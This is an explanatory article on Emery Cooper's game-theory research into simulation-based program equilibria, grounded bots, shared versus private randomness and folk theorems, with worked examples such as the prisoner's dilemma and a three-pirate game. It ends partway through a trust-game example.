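# Emery Cooper's Work on Simulation-Based Program Equilibria and Honest Prediction

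## Emery Cooper, FOCAL and games played by programs

Emery Cooper researches decision theory, the mathematical study of how agents should choose, and game theory, the mathematical study of what happens when several agents choose at once. Cooper's stated interests are decision theory, self-locating beliefs (beliefs about who or where in the world one is), and cooperation and conflict between AI systems. Cooper worked until 2023 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, whose *Team* page lists Cooper as a summer research fellow in 2020. Cooper is now at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. Vincent Conitzer, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, directs the lab. Its assistant director is Conitzer's PhD student Caspar Oesterheld, who was a researcher at the Center from 2016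 to 2018.

Cooper's two main results appear in papers with different sets of authors. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies forecasts that influence what they forecast. Its authors, in order, are Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who contributed equally, Cooper, whose listed affiliation is the Center, and Rubi Hudson. Cooper is first author of *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. That paper lists Carnegie Mellon as the affiliation of all three authors, but Cooper began the project at the Center.

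### Submitting a program instead of a move

The AAAI paper belongs to a small literature on games played by computer programs. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes a version in which two strangers each choose between taking 1 for themselves and giving 3 to the other. Each cares only about their own total. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

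| | Player 2 gives | Player 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 takes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by taking than by giving. So both take and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had given. Both taking is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices, one for each player, from which nobody gains by switching alone. If both gave, either player could get 4 by switching to taking, so both giving is not an equilibrium.

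In a program game, each player instead submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input, can also read its own, and outputs a move, possibly at random. The players then receive the payoffs in the table. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own program. The players still meet only once, and nobody has to enforce a promise.

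The bad outcome, mutual taking, is still an equilibrium in the new setup, because if one player submits a program that always takes, the other can do no better than to submit the same. But access to source code adds other equilibria, some of them much better.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that this game could model AI agents whose code other agents can inspect, smart contracts, language models acting on prompts that the other side can read, or institutions with transparent rules. Oesterheld's example in the interview is a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. The model does not fit stock markets, for example. Programs already do much of the trading there, but the game is close to zero-sum, so trading firms have a strong reason to hide their code.

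### Cooperating only with a copy

The idea predates its name. R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 all arrived at the same program for the prisoner's dilemma, as Oesterheld (2022) recounts in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. The program gives if the opponent's program is identical to it and takes otherwise.

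If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs give, and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces an opponent that takes, and so gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual giving is now an equilibrium.

The threat behind this equilibrium is the payoff of 1, which is each player's minimax payoff, the most a player can secure when all the others act to hold that player's payoff down. Tennenholtz showed which payoffs such threats can support. In the form that Cooper and colleagues give, with some restrictions on the allowed programs so that they always halt, a set of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing independently, with randomisation allowed, and every player gets at least their minimax payoff. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. The best-known ones concern repeated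 games, where players can punish a misdeed in the next round. In a program game, which is played only once, the punishment has to be written into the programs.

The construction generalises the copy check. Each player submits a program that contains the agreed strategies. If all the texts match, each program plays its player's agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, the other programs play strategies that hold that player down to the minimax payoff.

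The theorem permits much more than mutual giving. In one example from the interview, player 1 gives 60% of the time and player 2 always gives. Player 1 then averages 3 from the other player plus 0.4 from taking, or 3.4, and player 2 averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. This is an equilibrium because if player 2 submits any less generous program, player 1's program takes every time, leaving player 2 with at most 1. It would not be an equilibrium for player 2 to always give and player 1 to always take, because player 2 would get 0 and could secure at least 1 by taking.

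Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems, which game theorists often treat as good news, because they allow nearly everything, including many outcomes in which someone does very badly. The players also still have to settle on one equilibrium out of a great many.

### What an extra space does

A more immediate problem is that the copy check compares text. Suppose player 1 submits the program as written, and player 2 submits the same program with one extra space. The space makes no difference that either player cares about. But the strings no longer match, so both programs take, and each player gets 1 instead of 3. The same happens if player 2 writes "if the programs differ, take; otherwise give", which is the same rule with its clauses swapped.

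Howard had already noticed the trouble with spaces, according to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) in *Program equilibrium*. The theorem still holds, since two identical copies are in equilibrium and a player who adds a space loses by it. But this equilibrium is hard to reach unless the players can talk beforehand and agree on a text. People who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and as part of much larger systems, will not write exactly the same characters by luck.

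The program cannot, in general, check for the same behaviour instead of the same text because, as van der Hoek and colleagues point out, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that try to determine only what the opponent will do in this game.

### Looking for a proof

One family of programs relies on logic. Its basic member, which Barasz and colleagues published in 2014, searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will give when facing it. It gives if it finds a proof and takes otherwise.

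When such a program plays a copy of itself, this looks circular, because each program's move depends on what can be proved about the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs give. The code alone is enough to prove that if P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other gives and will therefore give. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable.

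Which action the programs search for matters a lot, because the same argument works with giving and taking swapped. If each of two programs searches for a proof that the other takes, and itself takes if it finds one and gives otherwise, both will take.

One variant, which hardly needs the theorem, looks for a proof of the statement "if I give, my opponent gives". Against an exact copy, the two halves of that statement are equivalent, so the proof is trivial. In either version, an extra space in the code does no harm, because it does not change what can be proved about a program's output.

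As described, these are not quite programs, because no procedure can determine in general whether a proof exists. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the programs still cooperate if each checks only proofs up to some sufficiently large length. A practical problem is harder to solve. If the opponent is a large neural network, as Cooper and colleagues note, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. Filan and Oesterheld both read the proofs more loosely, as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, though neither is sure how well the logic applies to beliefs that fall short of proof.

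### The grounded bot

The other approach is to simulate the opponent by running its program. The obvious version copies the opponent's move. This works if only one player does it, but if both do, player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's, and so on forever.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018, cited in later papers by its 2019 journal issue) introduced a small repair, the grounded bot for the prisoner's dilemma. With some small probability ε, this program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with itself as the input and copies the resulting move.

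Suppose two copies of the program play each other with ε = 0.1. Player 1's program gives at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise it simulates player 2's program, which makes the same choice using its own random number, and so on. The chain contains nine simulations on average. The chance that it runs past fifty is about half a percent, and the chance that it never ends is zero. The last program in the chain gives without running a simulation, and each program above it copies the move of the one it simulated, so player 1's program gives too. Player 2's program goes through the same process with its own random numbers. Both players therefore give every time, and each gets 3.

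If one player switches to a program that always takes, the grounded bot still gives with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent, which takes, so the bot takes too. The defecting player gets 1 from taking and another 3 with probability ε, for an average of 1 + 3ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 1.3, compared with 3 from cooperation. The grounded bot's owner averages 1 − ε, or 0.9, slightly below the minimax payoff.

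A player could also deviate by taking only some of the time. If a program gives with probability q against the grounded bot, the bot gives with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The deviating player then averages (1 − q) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε). If ε is below 2/3, this average grows with q, so giving every time is the best reply. If ε is exactly 2/3, the player is indifferent. This is why Oesterheld's note requires ε to be no larger than 2/3 for these payoffs.

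With a smaller ε, the program cooperates with defectors less often, but the chains of simulations get longer. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 at ε = 0.01. Filan objected that simulating repeatedly is wasteful when the answer is already clear. Oesterheld largely agreed, and suggested that a good compiler could detect the pattern and sample the depth of the chain directly, without making the calls.

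The grounded bot resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Giving blindly corresponds to cooperating in the first round. Oesterheld generalised this to other two-player games. Any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's previous move can become a program that acts blindly with probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and reacts to the simulated move.

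Oesterheld proved that the grounded bot and both of the proof-based programs cooperate with each other, and that each pairing is an equilibrium. If they did not cooperate, players would have to agree on a design, and the extra-space problem would return one level up. In the case of the grounded bot and the second proof-based program, one can prove from the bot's code that if its opponent gives, the bot gives. The proof-based program searches for a proof of that statement, so it gives, and then the bot does too. The copy-checking program takes against all of them.

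The grounded bot also gives to a program that gives unconditionally, and so earns 3 where it could have earned 4. Another proof-based program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent takes, with high enough probability, against a program that always takes. It too cooperates with the grounded bot, provided the probability it requires is at most 1 − ε. In the interview, Oesterheld was not convinced that exploiting unconditional givers is always wise, because a player who knows this literature might submit one on purpose, as part of a random mix with programs that check how their opponent treats unconditional givers. In an open tournament, where many entries are naive, Oesterheld would exploit them.

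"Robust" is an informal term here, and Oesterheld recalled a game theorist at the AAAI poster who found it strange that no solution concept captures it. Intuitively, a robust program should respond to what its opponent does and ignore how its opponent is written. The grounded bot does this without needing proofs. But because it runs one simulation and reacts to one move, it is largely confined to two-player games and achieves far fewer equilibria than Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper's generalised grounded bot addresses these limitations.

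### Choosing when one may be the simulation

In a program game, a player chooses a program from outside the game. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use Newcomb's problem to consider how an agent should choose if it might itself be a simulation. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a powerful predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. But an agent choosing a policy in advance would commit to taking only the opaque box.

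But suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the simulation, and the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box forgoes $1,000. On purely causal grounds, one-boxing therefore has an expected advantage of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

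Suppose the predictor simulates the agent only if a coin lands tails, and otherwise fills the box at random. There is then one decision on heads and two on tails. Thirding, a rule that weights every copy of the agent equally, gives the agent a one-third chance of being the simulation. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that when all the dependence comes from exact copies, causal decision theory can endorse the policy that is best in advance if the agent uses a generalised form of this rule.

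Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is a certain kind of polynomial in the agent's probabilities of acting, simulations reproduce it exactly and generalised thirding still applies. If it is only continuous, a series of simulation models approximates it, and some of the policies causal decision theory endorses in those models converge on the best ones. If it is differentiable, a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding assigns self-locating beliefs without any simulations in the model. Causal decision theory then always endorses the best policies, though it may endorse others too. For some discontinuous dependences, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always works.

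## Cooperation by simulation when programs share random numbers

Oesterheld's grounded bot runs one simulation at a time, which is enough against one opponent. With three players, the obvious extension acts without simulating with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents. If all three players submit such a bot, every simulation that does not stop immediately starts two more. At ε = 0.1, a program starts 1.8 simulations on average, those start 3.24 in total, and the average reaches 357 at the tenth level.

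Worse, the simulations may never end. Cooper and colleagues calculate how likely they are to stop. Let f(t) be the probability that no chain of simulations goes deeper than t. Then f(0) = ε, because the program has to stop immediately. For larger t, f(t) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t − 1)², because the program either stops immediately or starts two simulations that must both finish within t − 1 levels. If ε is below one half, these values never exceed ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, they rise from 0.1 to 0.109 to 0.1107, approaching 1/9, so the programs run forever without making a move eight times out of nine. Raising ε to one half or more fixes this, but then the programs ignore their opponents at least half the time.

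A bot could instead simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, and copy its move. This works in some games, such as a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player either gives 1 to everybody, themselves included, or keeps 2. A player who defects by keeping 2 gains 1. But at ε = 0.1, this makes each of the other two defect about 82% of the time, so the player loses 1.64. Cooperation is an equilibrium in this game for any ε up to 1/3.

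It works because defecting hurts everyone, so a bot need not know who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, the bot does need to know. Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to every player, themselves included, and keeping 8. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 the other way. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. Player 2 would gain 5 by keeping the 8. Deterring this takes both a transfer by player 1 and a defection by player 3, each of which lowers player 2's payoff by 3. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and finds a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 is just punishing player 3, in which case the transfer would reward player 3 for defecting first.

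Even with two players, a bot that reacts to one simulated move cannot follow a rule like "cooperate until the first defection, then never again", because that rule requires a longer history.

### Counting down a shared list

Cooper's solution depends on where programs get their random numbers. In the model, each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, instead of drawing them as it runs, and is otherwise deterministic. A program that runs a simulation also supplies the simulation's list, and can use it to control when the simulation stops.

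Suppose first that all the submitted programs receive the same list, the setting that the paper calls correlated. The generalised grounded bot then does the following:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it makes an opening move without simulating anything.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the list with its first T numbers removed. It then runs them all again with T − 1 numbers removed, and so on until it removes only one.
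4. It treats the results as a record of T earlier rounds, applies some rule to this record, and outputs a move.

Suppose three such bots play with ε = 0.1, and the shared list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is the third, so T = 2.

| List a program receives | T | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, … | 0 | Moves at once (round 1) |
| 0.35, 0.04, … | 1 | Runs all three programs on the list starting at 0.04, then moves (round 2) |
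| 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, … | 2 | Runs all three programs on each of the two shorter lists, then makes the real move (round 3) |

Each real program starts six simulations. Three of these receive the list starting at 0.35 and start three more each, for a total of 15. Every simulation receives a shorter list than the program that started it, and any program whose list starts at 0.04 stops without simulating, so no chain of simulations can go deeper than two. The 2018 bot could not guarantee this limit because each simulation used fresh random numbers to decide whether to stop.

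A program that receives the list starting at 0.35 cannot tell that 0.62 came before it, because the same list could have arrived at the start of the real game. In any round, the program's move is the real one with probability ε. Otherwise, the move only goes into the record that later rounds use. At ε = 0.1, a program that defects is nine times as likely to be revealing its defection to the other programs as to be gaining from it.

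Cooper and colleagues prove that these bots halt against each other with probability 1, even if each has a different ε. They also halt if one player submits a quite different program, provided that program never simulates itself, removes at most some fixed number of entries from the list, and meets a few technical conditions. For example, a program that runs one opponent on the full list and copies its move will halt against these bots, though two such programs would run forever against each other.

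The programs are certain to halt, but they can take a long time. With three players, the number of simulations goes from 3 at T = 1 to 15 at T = 2 and 63 at T = 3, and passes a million at T = 10. At ε = 0.1, the expected running time is infinite because each value of T requires roughly four times as many simulations as the one before but is only 10% less likely.

Almost all of this work is duplication. At T = 10 there are only 30 different simulations, one for each combination of program and list. If the programs store each result and reuse it, a technique called memoization, the average number of simulations at ε = 0.1 is at most 27. The expected running time is then finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, as long as the rule the bots apply to the record is quick to compute.

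### One real round of a repeated game

The record has the form of a history from a repeated game. After each round of that game, the game ends with probability ε, and otherwise the players move again, knowing what everyone did before. But in the program game, only the last round really happens.

The two games nevertheless give the same payoffs, up to a constant factor. Suppose all the players, or all but one, submit generalised grounded bots with the same ε, and any remaining player submits a program that halts against them. Then each player's expected payoff in the program game is exactly ε times their expected total in the repeated game. This is because round t of the repeated game takes place with probability (1 − ε)^(t − 1), and is the last round with probability ε times that. Counting only the last round therefore gives each round the same relative weight as adding them all up. At ε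 = 0.1, for example, the repeated game lasts ten rounds on average, so a player who earns 10 per round has an expected total of 100 in the repeated game and an expected payoff of 10 in the program game.

This result also covers deviations, because the remaining player can submit any program that halts. What that program does when T numbers come before the stopping point amounts to a strategy for round T + 1, so a deviating program cannot gain more than a repeated-game strategy could. Therefore, if the bots' rules are an equilibrium of the repeated game, the bots are a program equilibrium.

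Cooper and colleagues' folk theorem says that if players can achieve certain payoffs on average, and these give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, then some program equilibrium of these bots produces them when ε is small enough. In the proof, the players follow a fixed sequence of moves that gives these payoffs on average. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff from then on. The deviating player can gain only if the current round is the real one, which has probability ε, and loses if the real round comes later.

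The theorem covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's because the players can coordinate their choices, though it excludes payoffs exactly equal to the minimax. Suppose two players each pick A or B. If both pick A, they get 3 and 1, if both pick B, they get 1 and 3, and if they differ, they get nothing. If they choose independently, the highest equal payoffs they can average are 1 each. If they coordinate so that both pick A half the time and both pick B the other half, they average 2 each.

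Two earlier constructions also coordinate when simulations stop, but they rely on a shared device. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let programs read the exact probabilities of each other's actions, so one simulation per opponent is enough. Cooper's bots instead get a single move from each run. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a machine that shows all the players the same nested simulation of their game before they move. Cooper's bots do roughly the same thing without the machine.

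### Why private random numbers cause trouble

In the full model, each program also receives a private list of random numbers. These numbers could make the record inaccurate. Suppose a program defects whenever its first private number is below 0.3. A program that simulates it cannot see its numbers and has to supply a different list, so the simulated move may differ from the real one. And if a program supplied the same private list to two simulated opponents, their moves would be linked in the simulation but independent in reality.

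The bots therefore run their simulations in a special mode, recording a marker in place of the move if the simulated program reads its private list. Passing the list on to another simulation does not count as reading it. Ideally, the bots would record the marker only if the private numbers affected the move, but no algorithm can decide that for every program.

The bots then treat the marker as a deviation and punish it. Since everything in the record now depends only on the shared list, all the bots have the same record and can punish the same player at the same time. The bots don't need private numbers for the agreed moves, because a fixed sequence of moves can produce the required average payoffs.

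### Three pirates and a lawyer

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by running off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If any pirates defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing, because the defectors drop the remaining gold in the sea.

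One lawyer doesn't help against a defector, because the pirate who hired the lawyer ends up with no money to pay them. If nobody defects, that pirate pays 1 for an unneeded lawyer and gets 9. But if at least two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a fair split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

| Pirate 1 | Pirate 2 | Pirate 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 10, 10, 10 |
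| Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | 14, 0, 0 |
| Defects | Hires a lawyer | Cooperates | 14, 0, 0 |
| Defects | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer | 9, 9, 9 |

Full cooperation gives each pirate 10. Without programs, it is not an equilibrium, because any pirate could get 14 by defecting alone. But any two pirates can hold the third to 9 by hiring lawyers, so no pirate's minimax payoff is above 9. Since 10 is more than that, the folk theorem implies that some set of generalised grounded bots makes full cooperation an equilibrium.

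It is enough for each bot to cooperate if its record contains only cooperation and to hire a lawyer otherwise. Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that first defects in a particular round. With probability ε, that round is the real one, and pirate 1 gets 14 instead of 10. With probability 1 − ε, the real round comes later. By then both other bots have the defection in their records, so they hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9 instead of 10. Pirate 1 does not benefit on average from defecting if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, which holds when ε is at most 1/5. At ε = 0.1, the expected gain is 0.4 and the expected loss is 0.9.

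The punishment works only if both of the other pirates hire lawyers at the same time. The shared list ensures this by giving their bots the same record. No simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation here with private random numbers alone.

### What the players have to agree on

In the February 2026 interview, Filan objected that the scheme seems to require a lot of coordination, because the world has many public sources of random numbers and it is not obvious which one to use or how to turn it into a list. Oesterheld agreed that this is a disadvantage compared with the original bot. It is a milder form of the extra-space problem. The players can write their programs differently, but they need the same list, and the theorem also requires them to use the same ε.

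If the programs use different values of ε, they still halt, as Oesterheld pointed out, at the latest when they reach a number below every program's ε. But their play no longer corresponds to a repeated game. If the list begins 0.62, 0.15, 0.04, a bot with ε = 0.2 computes T = 1 and a bot with ε = 0.1 computes T = 2, so their values for the current round differ. They may well still cooperate, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

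Using different lists is a bigger problem because it puts the players back in the setting without shared randomness. Each bot still simulates a consistent repeated game, but each simulates a different one. In the interview, Oesterheld first said that the programs would halt once both lists signaled a stop, but he corrected this to the account above in a note added to the transcript.

The players may not need an outside source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player could put a random string of bits into their program. The programs would combine the strings, making each bit of the result 1 if an odd number of players have a 1 in that position. They would then use the result to generate a list. If the others choose their strings at random, no player can bias the result by choosing their own string differently.

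But a finite string can generate only finitely many lists, so there is a largest possible T. A program that detected it had reached this maximum could not be in a simulation, and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long strings, exploiting this would take too many resources and gain very little, but they leave the question for future work. The players would still have to agree on the procedure, though that seems easier than agreeing on every character of a program.

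Filan also questioned punishing players for using private random numbers, since a player might reasonably consider these their own business and never guess that using them counts as a deviation. Oesterheld called this a reasonable point and said that the answer should depend on how much harm private numbers can do in the game at hand. If a thief picks one of twenty things to steal at random, the others may be able to stop the theft only by predicting which, so keeping the random number secret is itself a threat to them.

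Private randomness also has more innocent uses, such as choosing a password. If a program must choose its password with the shared random numbers, all the other programs can work out what it is. Oesterheld answered that the bots could punish anyone who used the password to break in, though Filan noted that an equilibrium might also permit break-ins. A bot that punished private randomness only where it was dangerous would allow the harmless uses, but the proof of the folk theorem uses bots that always punish it.

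### Unfair equilibria

Like Tennenholtz's folk theorem, this one covers very bad outcomes. In the pirate game, pirates 1 and 2 can leave pirate 3 with nothing by both defecting, so pirate 3's minimax payoff is 0. The theorem therefore also allows an equilibrium in which pirates 1 and 2 defect together 95% of the time and everyone cooperates otherwise. Pirates 1 and 2 then average 13.8 gold pieces each, and pirate 3 averages half a gold piece.

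Pirates 1 and 2 both defecting is an equilibrium even without programs, and it remains one in the program game, as mutual taking does in the prisoner's dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes the same point for games in general.

Kovarik and colleagues accept that their device also permits outcomes worse than those of the original game, but do not expect them to occur. Players must choose to hand their decisions to an agent that others can simulate, and they are unlikely to do so unless they all expect to do better as a result. The argument seems to apply equally to submitting a readable program. But it offers pirate 3 little protection. If pirates 1 and 2 would otherwise take everything, they will not agree to a fair split that cuts their shares from 14 to 10.

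Oesterheld thought shared randomness might make a compromise easier to find, because players can mix outcomes, so the possible equilibrium payoffs form a continuous range rather than, say, six separate points. He also suggested giving programs less information about each other, which might leave fewer equilibria to choose from. He told Filan that in related work, where programs learn only how similar they are to their opponents, some results yield only good equilibria.

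## What simulation can achieve when random numbers are private

The folk theorem for generalised grounded bots relies on every program receiving the same list of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues also study the "uncorrelated" setting, where each program has only its own private list. The bot still simulates one round for each number before the first one below ε, but it can pass only its own list to its simulations.

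The bots still halt against each other with probability 1, and storing results still keeps the expected running time finite. But they no longer have a common record. Suppose ε = 0.1 and three players have these lists:

| Player | Private list | Rounds the bot simulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07, 0.44, … | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.81, … | 2 |
| 3 | 0.51, 0.08, 0.30, … | 1 |

Player 2's bot simulates two earlier rounds using player 2's random numbers, and player 3's bot simulates one using player 3's. Neither bot has player 1's numbers, which determine what player 1 does in the real game. If player 1's program defects at random, one bot may record a defection while the other does not, and neither bot can tell from its record whether player 1 is really defecting. When the bots share a list of random numbers, they rule this out by punishing the use of private ones, but they can't do that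 here because all the random numbers are private.

Each record still makes sense on its own. In the podcast interview, Filan suggested that a bot might mistake another player's punishment of player 1 for a new defection. Oesterheld disagreed, because all the programs in one bot's simulation run on the same list, so the bot can see from the record what the punisher was responding to. Problems arise when the real players act on different records. One bot may simulate a second bot punishing player 1 and therefore punish player 1 too, while the real second bot has recorded only cooperation and cooperates.

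### A defection that is hard to punish

In the pirate game, this makes full cooperation impossible for these bots. Each pirate gets 10 under full cooperation. Pirate 1 can get 14 by defecting, and the other two can limit pirate 1 to 9 only if both hire lawyers.

Suppose three bots cooperate whenever they play each other. If pirate 1 switched to a program that made a new random choice in each round, the others would usually detect it. At ε = 0.01, a record covers 99 rounds on average, so the record of a program that defects in 5% of rounds contains at least one defection about 83% of the time.

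Cooper and colleagues therefore give pirate 1 a program that makes the same choice in every round. It finds the first number below ε, looks at the next number, and defects if that number is below 3/4. A bot never removes these two numbers from the lists it passes on, so in any one bot's simulations, pirate 1 defects either in every round or in none.

With the lists above, pirate 1's program reads 0.44 and actually defects. Pirate 2's bot simulates the same program on a list where the crucial number is 0.81, so it records only cooperation and cooperates. Pirate 3's bot simulates it with 0.30 as the crucial number, so it records a defection. If pirate 3's bot responds by hiring a lawyer, pirate 1 still leaves with 14, because one lawyer is not enough.

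In general, each of the other two pirates detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. A pirate who detects nothing has the same record as if everyone had cooperated, so that pirate must cooperate.

Suppose pirates 2 and 3 each punish with probability 3/4 by hiring lawyers. Both hire lawyers 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, for an average of 13. Pirate 1's overall average is 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10 3/4.

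If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever pirate 1 defects, which contributes 3/4 × 14 = 10 1/2 to the expected payoff. When pirate 1 cooperates, the payoff is 10 if neither of the others defects and 0 otherwise. That adds 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 = 5/32, for a total of 10 21/32.

Mixing the two punishments leaves pirate 1 with at least a weighted average of these amounts. Pirate 1 therefore gets more than 10 in every case, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium, whatever rules the bots apply to their records.

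The probability of 3/4 is chosen so that neither punishment works:

| Probability that pirate 1 defects | Average if the others punish with lawyers | Average if the others punish by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 1/2 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 3/4 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Hiring lawyers is a poor response to occasional defection, because the two pirates rarely hire them at the same time. Defecting in return works better in that case, since a single defector leaves pirate 1 with nothing when pirate 1 cooperates. But it does not hurt pirate 1 when pirate 1 defects, so it fails if pirate 1 defects often.

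### Which payoffs the bots can reach

Cooper and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general condition. Suppose the players choose their strategies independently, and each has a fixed punishment for every possible deviation. One player then switches to another strategy with probability q, while each of the others independently punishes with the same probability q and otherwise plays as agreed. The bots can reach the original payoffs only if, for every player, some choice of punishments makes switching unprofitable for every new strategy and every q.

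Almost the same condition is also sufficient. The proof requires every switch to reduce the deviating player's payoff by at least some fixed multiple of q, so that the loss outweighs small errors, such as those that arise when a bot stops without simulating. When ε is small enough, the bots have an equilibrium with these payoffs.

The agreed strategies may involve chance, which allows equilibria that the 2018 grounded bot could not sustain even with two players. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2. Sending the money doubles it, and player 2 then returns either $4 (charitable) or $2 (greedy). The bots can sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 always sends the money and player 2 is charitable about half the time, so each gets about $3 on average.

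Player 2's bot does this by being charitable in odd-numbered rounds and greedy in even-numbered ones. Player 1's bot keeps the money if its record shows greed in an odd round. If, with probability q, player 2 switches to being greedy in every round, player 1 sends the money with probability about 1 − q, and player 2 averages about (1 − q)(3 + q), which is less than 3 for any q above zero. The 2018 bot sees only one move and cannot tell whether greed was agreed for that round, so it would have to punish the agreed behaviour too.

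### When the punishers need not coincide

The pirates fail because a lawyer is useful only if there is a second one. Each punishment does its damage separately in games where every player's payoff is a sum of effects, one from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games, in which private random numbers are enough to support any payoffs that the players can produce by choosing independently, as long as every player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma is one such game, since each player's payoff is what they take plus what the other gives.

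Each bot's move depends only on its own list of random numbers and the submitted programs, so the probability of each move is the same whether the lists are shared or private. Private lists change only how often particular moves occur together. If each payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one bot's move, this doesn't affect average payoffs, so the correspondence with a repeated game still holds.

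The theorem covers the three-player game that the 2018 bot could not handle. Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to everyone and keeping 8, and player 1 can move 3 from one of them to the other. With the longer record, player 1's bot can identify who defected first and take 3 from that player. Players 2 and 3 submit bots that give until they record a defection and keep the 8 after that.

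If player 2 defects with probability q, they gain 5q on average, because they keep 8 instead of receiving 3 from their own gift. Players 1 and 3 each detect the defection with probability at least q(1 − ε). Player 1 takes 3 if they detect it, and player 3 withholds a gift of 3 if they do, so player 2 loses at least 6q(1 − ε) on average. Defecting therefore leaves player 2 worse off on average if ε is below 1/6. At ε = 0.1, for example, player 2 gains 5q and loses at least 5.4q.

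The two punishments are independent, but this doesn't affect player 2's average loss. If q is 1/2 and ε is negligible, both occur a quarter of the time and exactly one occurs half the time, for an average loss of 3. If they always occurred together, player 2 would lose 6 half the time, which is also 3 on average.

### Programs that learn only by simulating

The pirate result so far applies only to grounded bots, so a cleverer program might still succeed. Cooper and colleagues therefore define a much larger class, called simulationist programs. A simulationist program uses the other submitted programs only by running them. It may choose any random numbers for them, but the opponents it gives them must be submitted programs or other simulationist programs.

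The definition is recursive, but it has a starting point because a program that ignores its opponents and always makes the same move satisfies it. Grounded bots also satisfy it.

Without the restriction on opponents, a program could use simulations to read its opponent's text indirectly. Suppose player 2 submits the 2018 grounded bot. Player 1's program could simulate the bot against a third program that cooperates only if its opponent's code contains an extra space. The bot would usually simulate that third program and copy its move. Player 1's program would then learn from the bot's move whether the bot's code contains the space. This would bring back the sensitivity to wording that simulation was meant to avoid.

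Another trust game shows that the larger class can achieve more. Player 1 again has $3 to keep or send, and sending doubles it, but now player 2 either returns $4 and keeps $2 (fair) or keeps all $6 (greedy).

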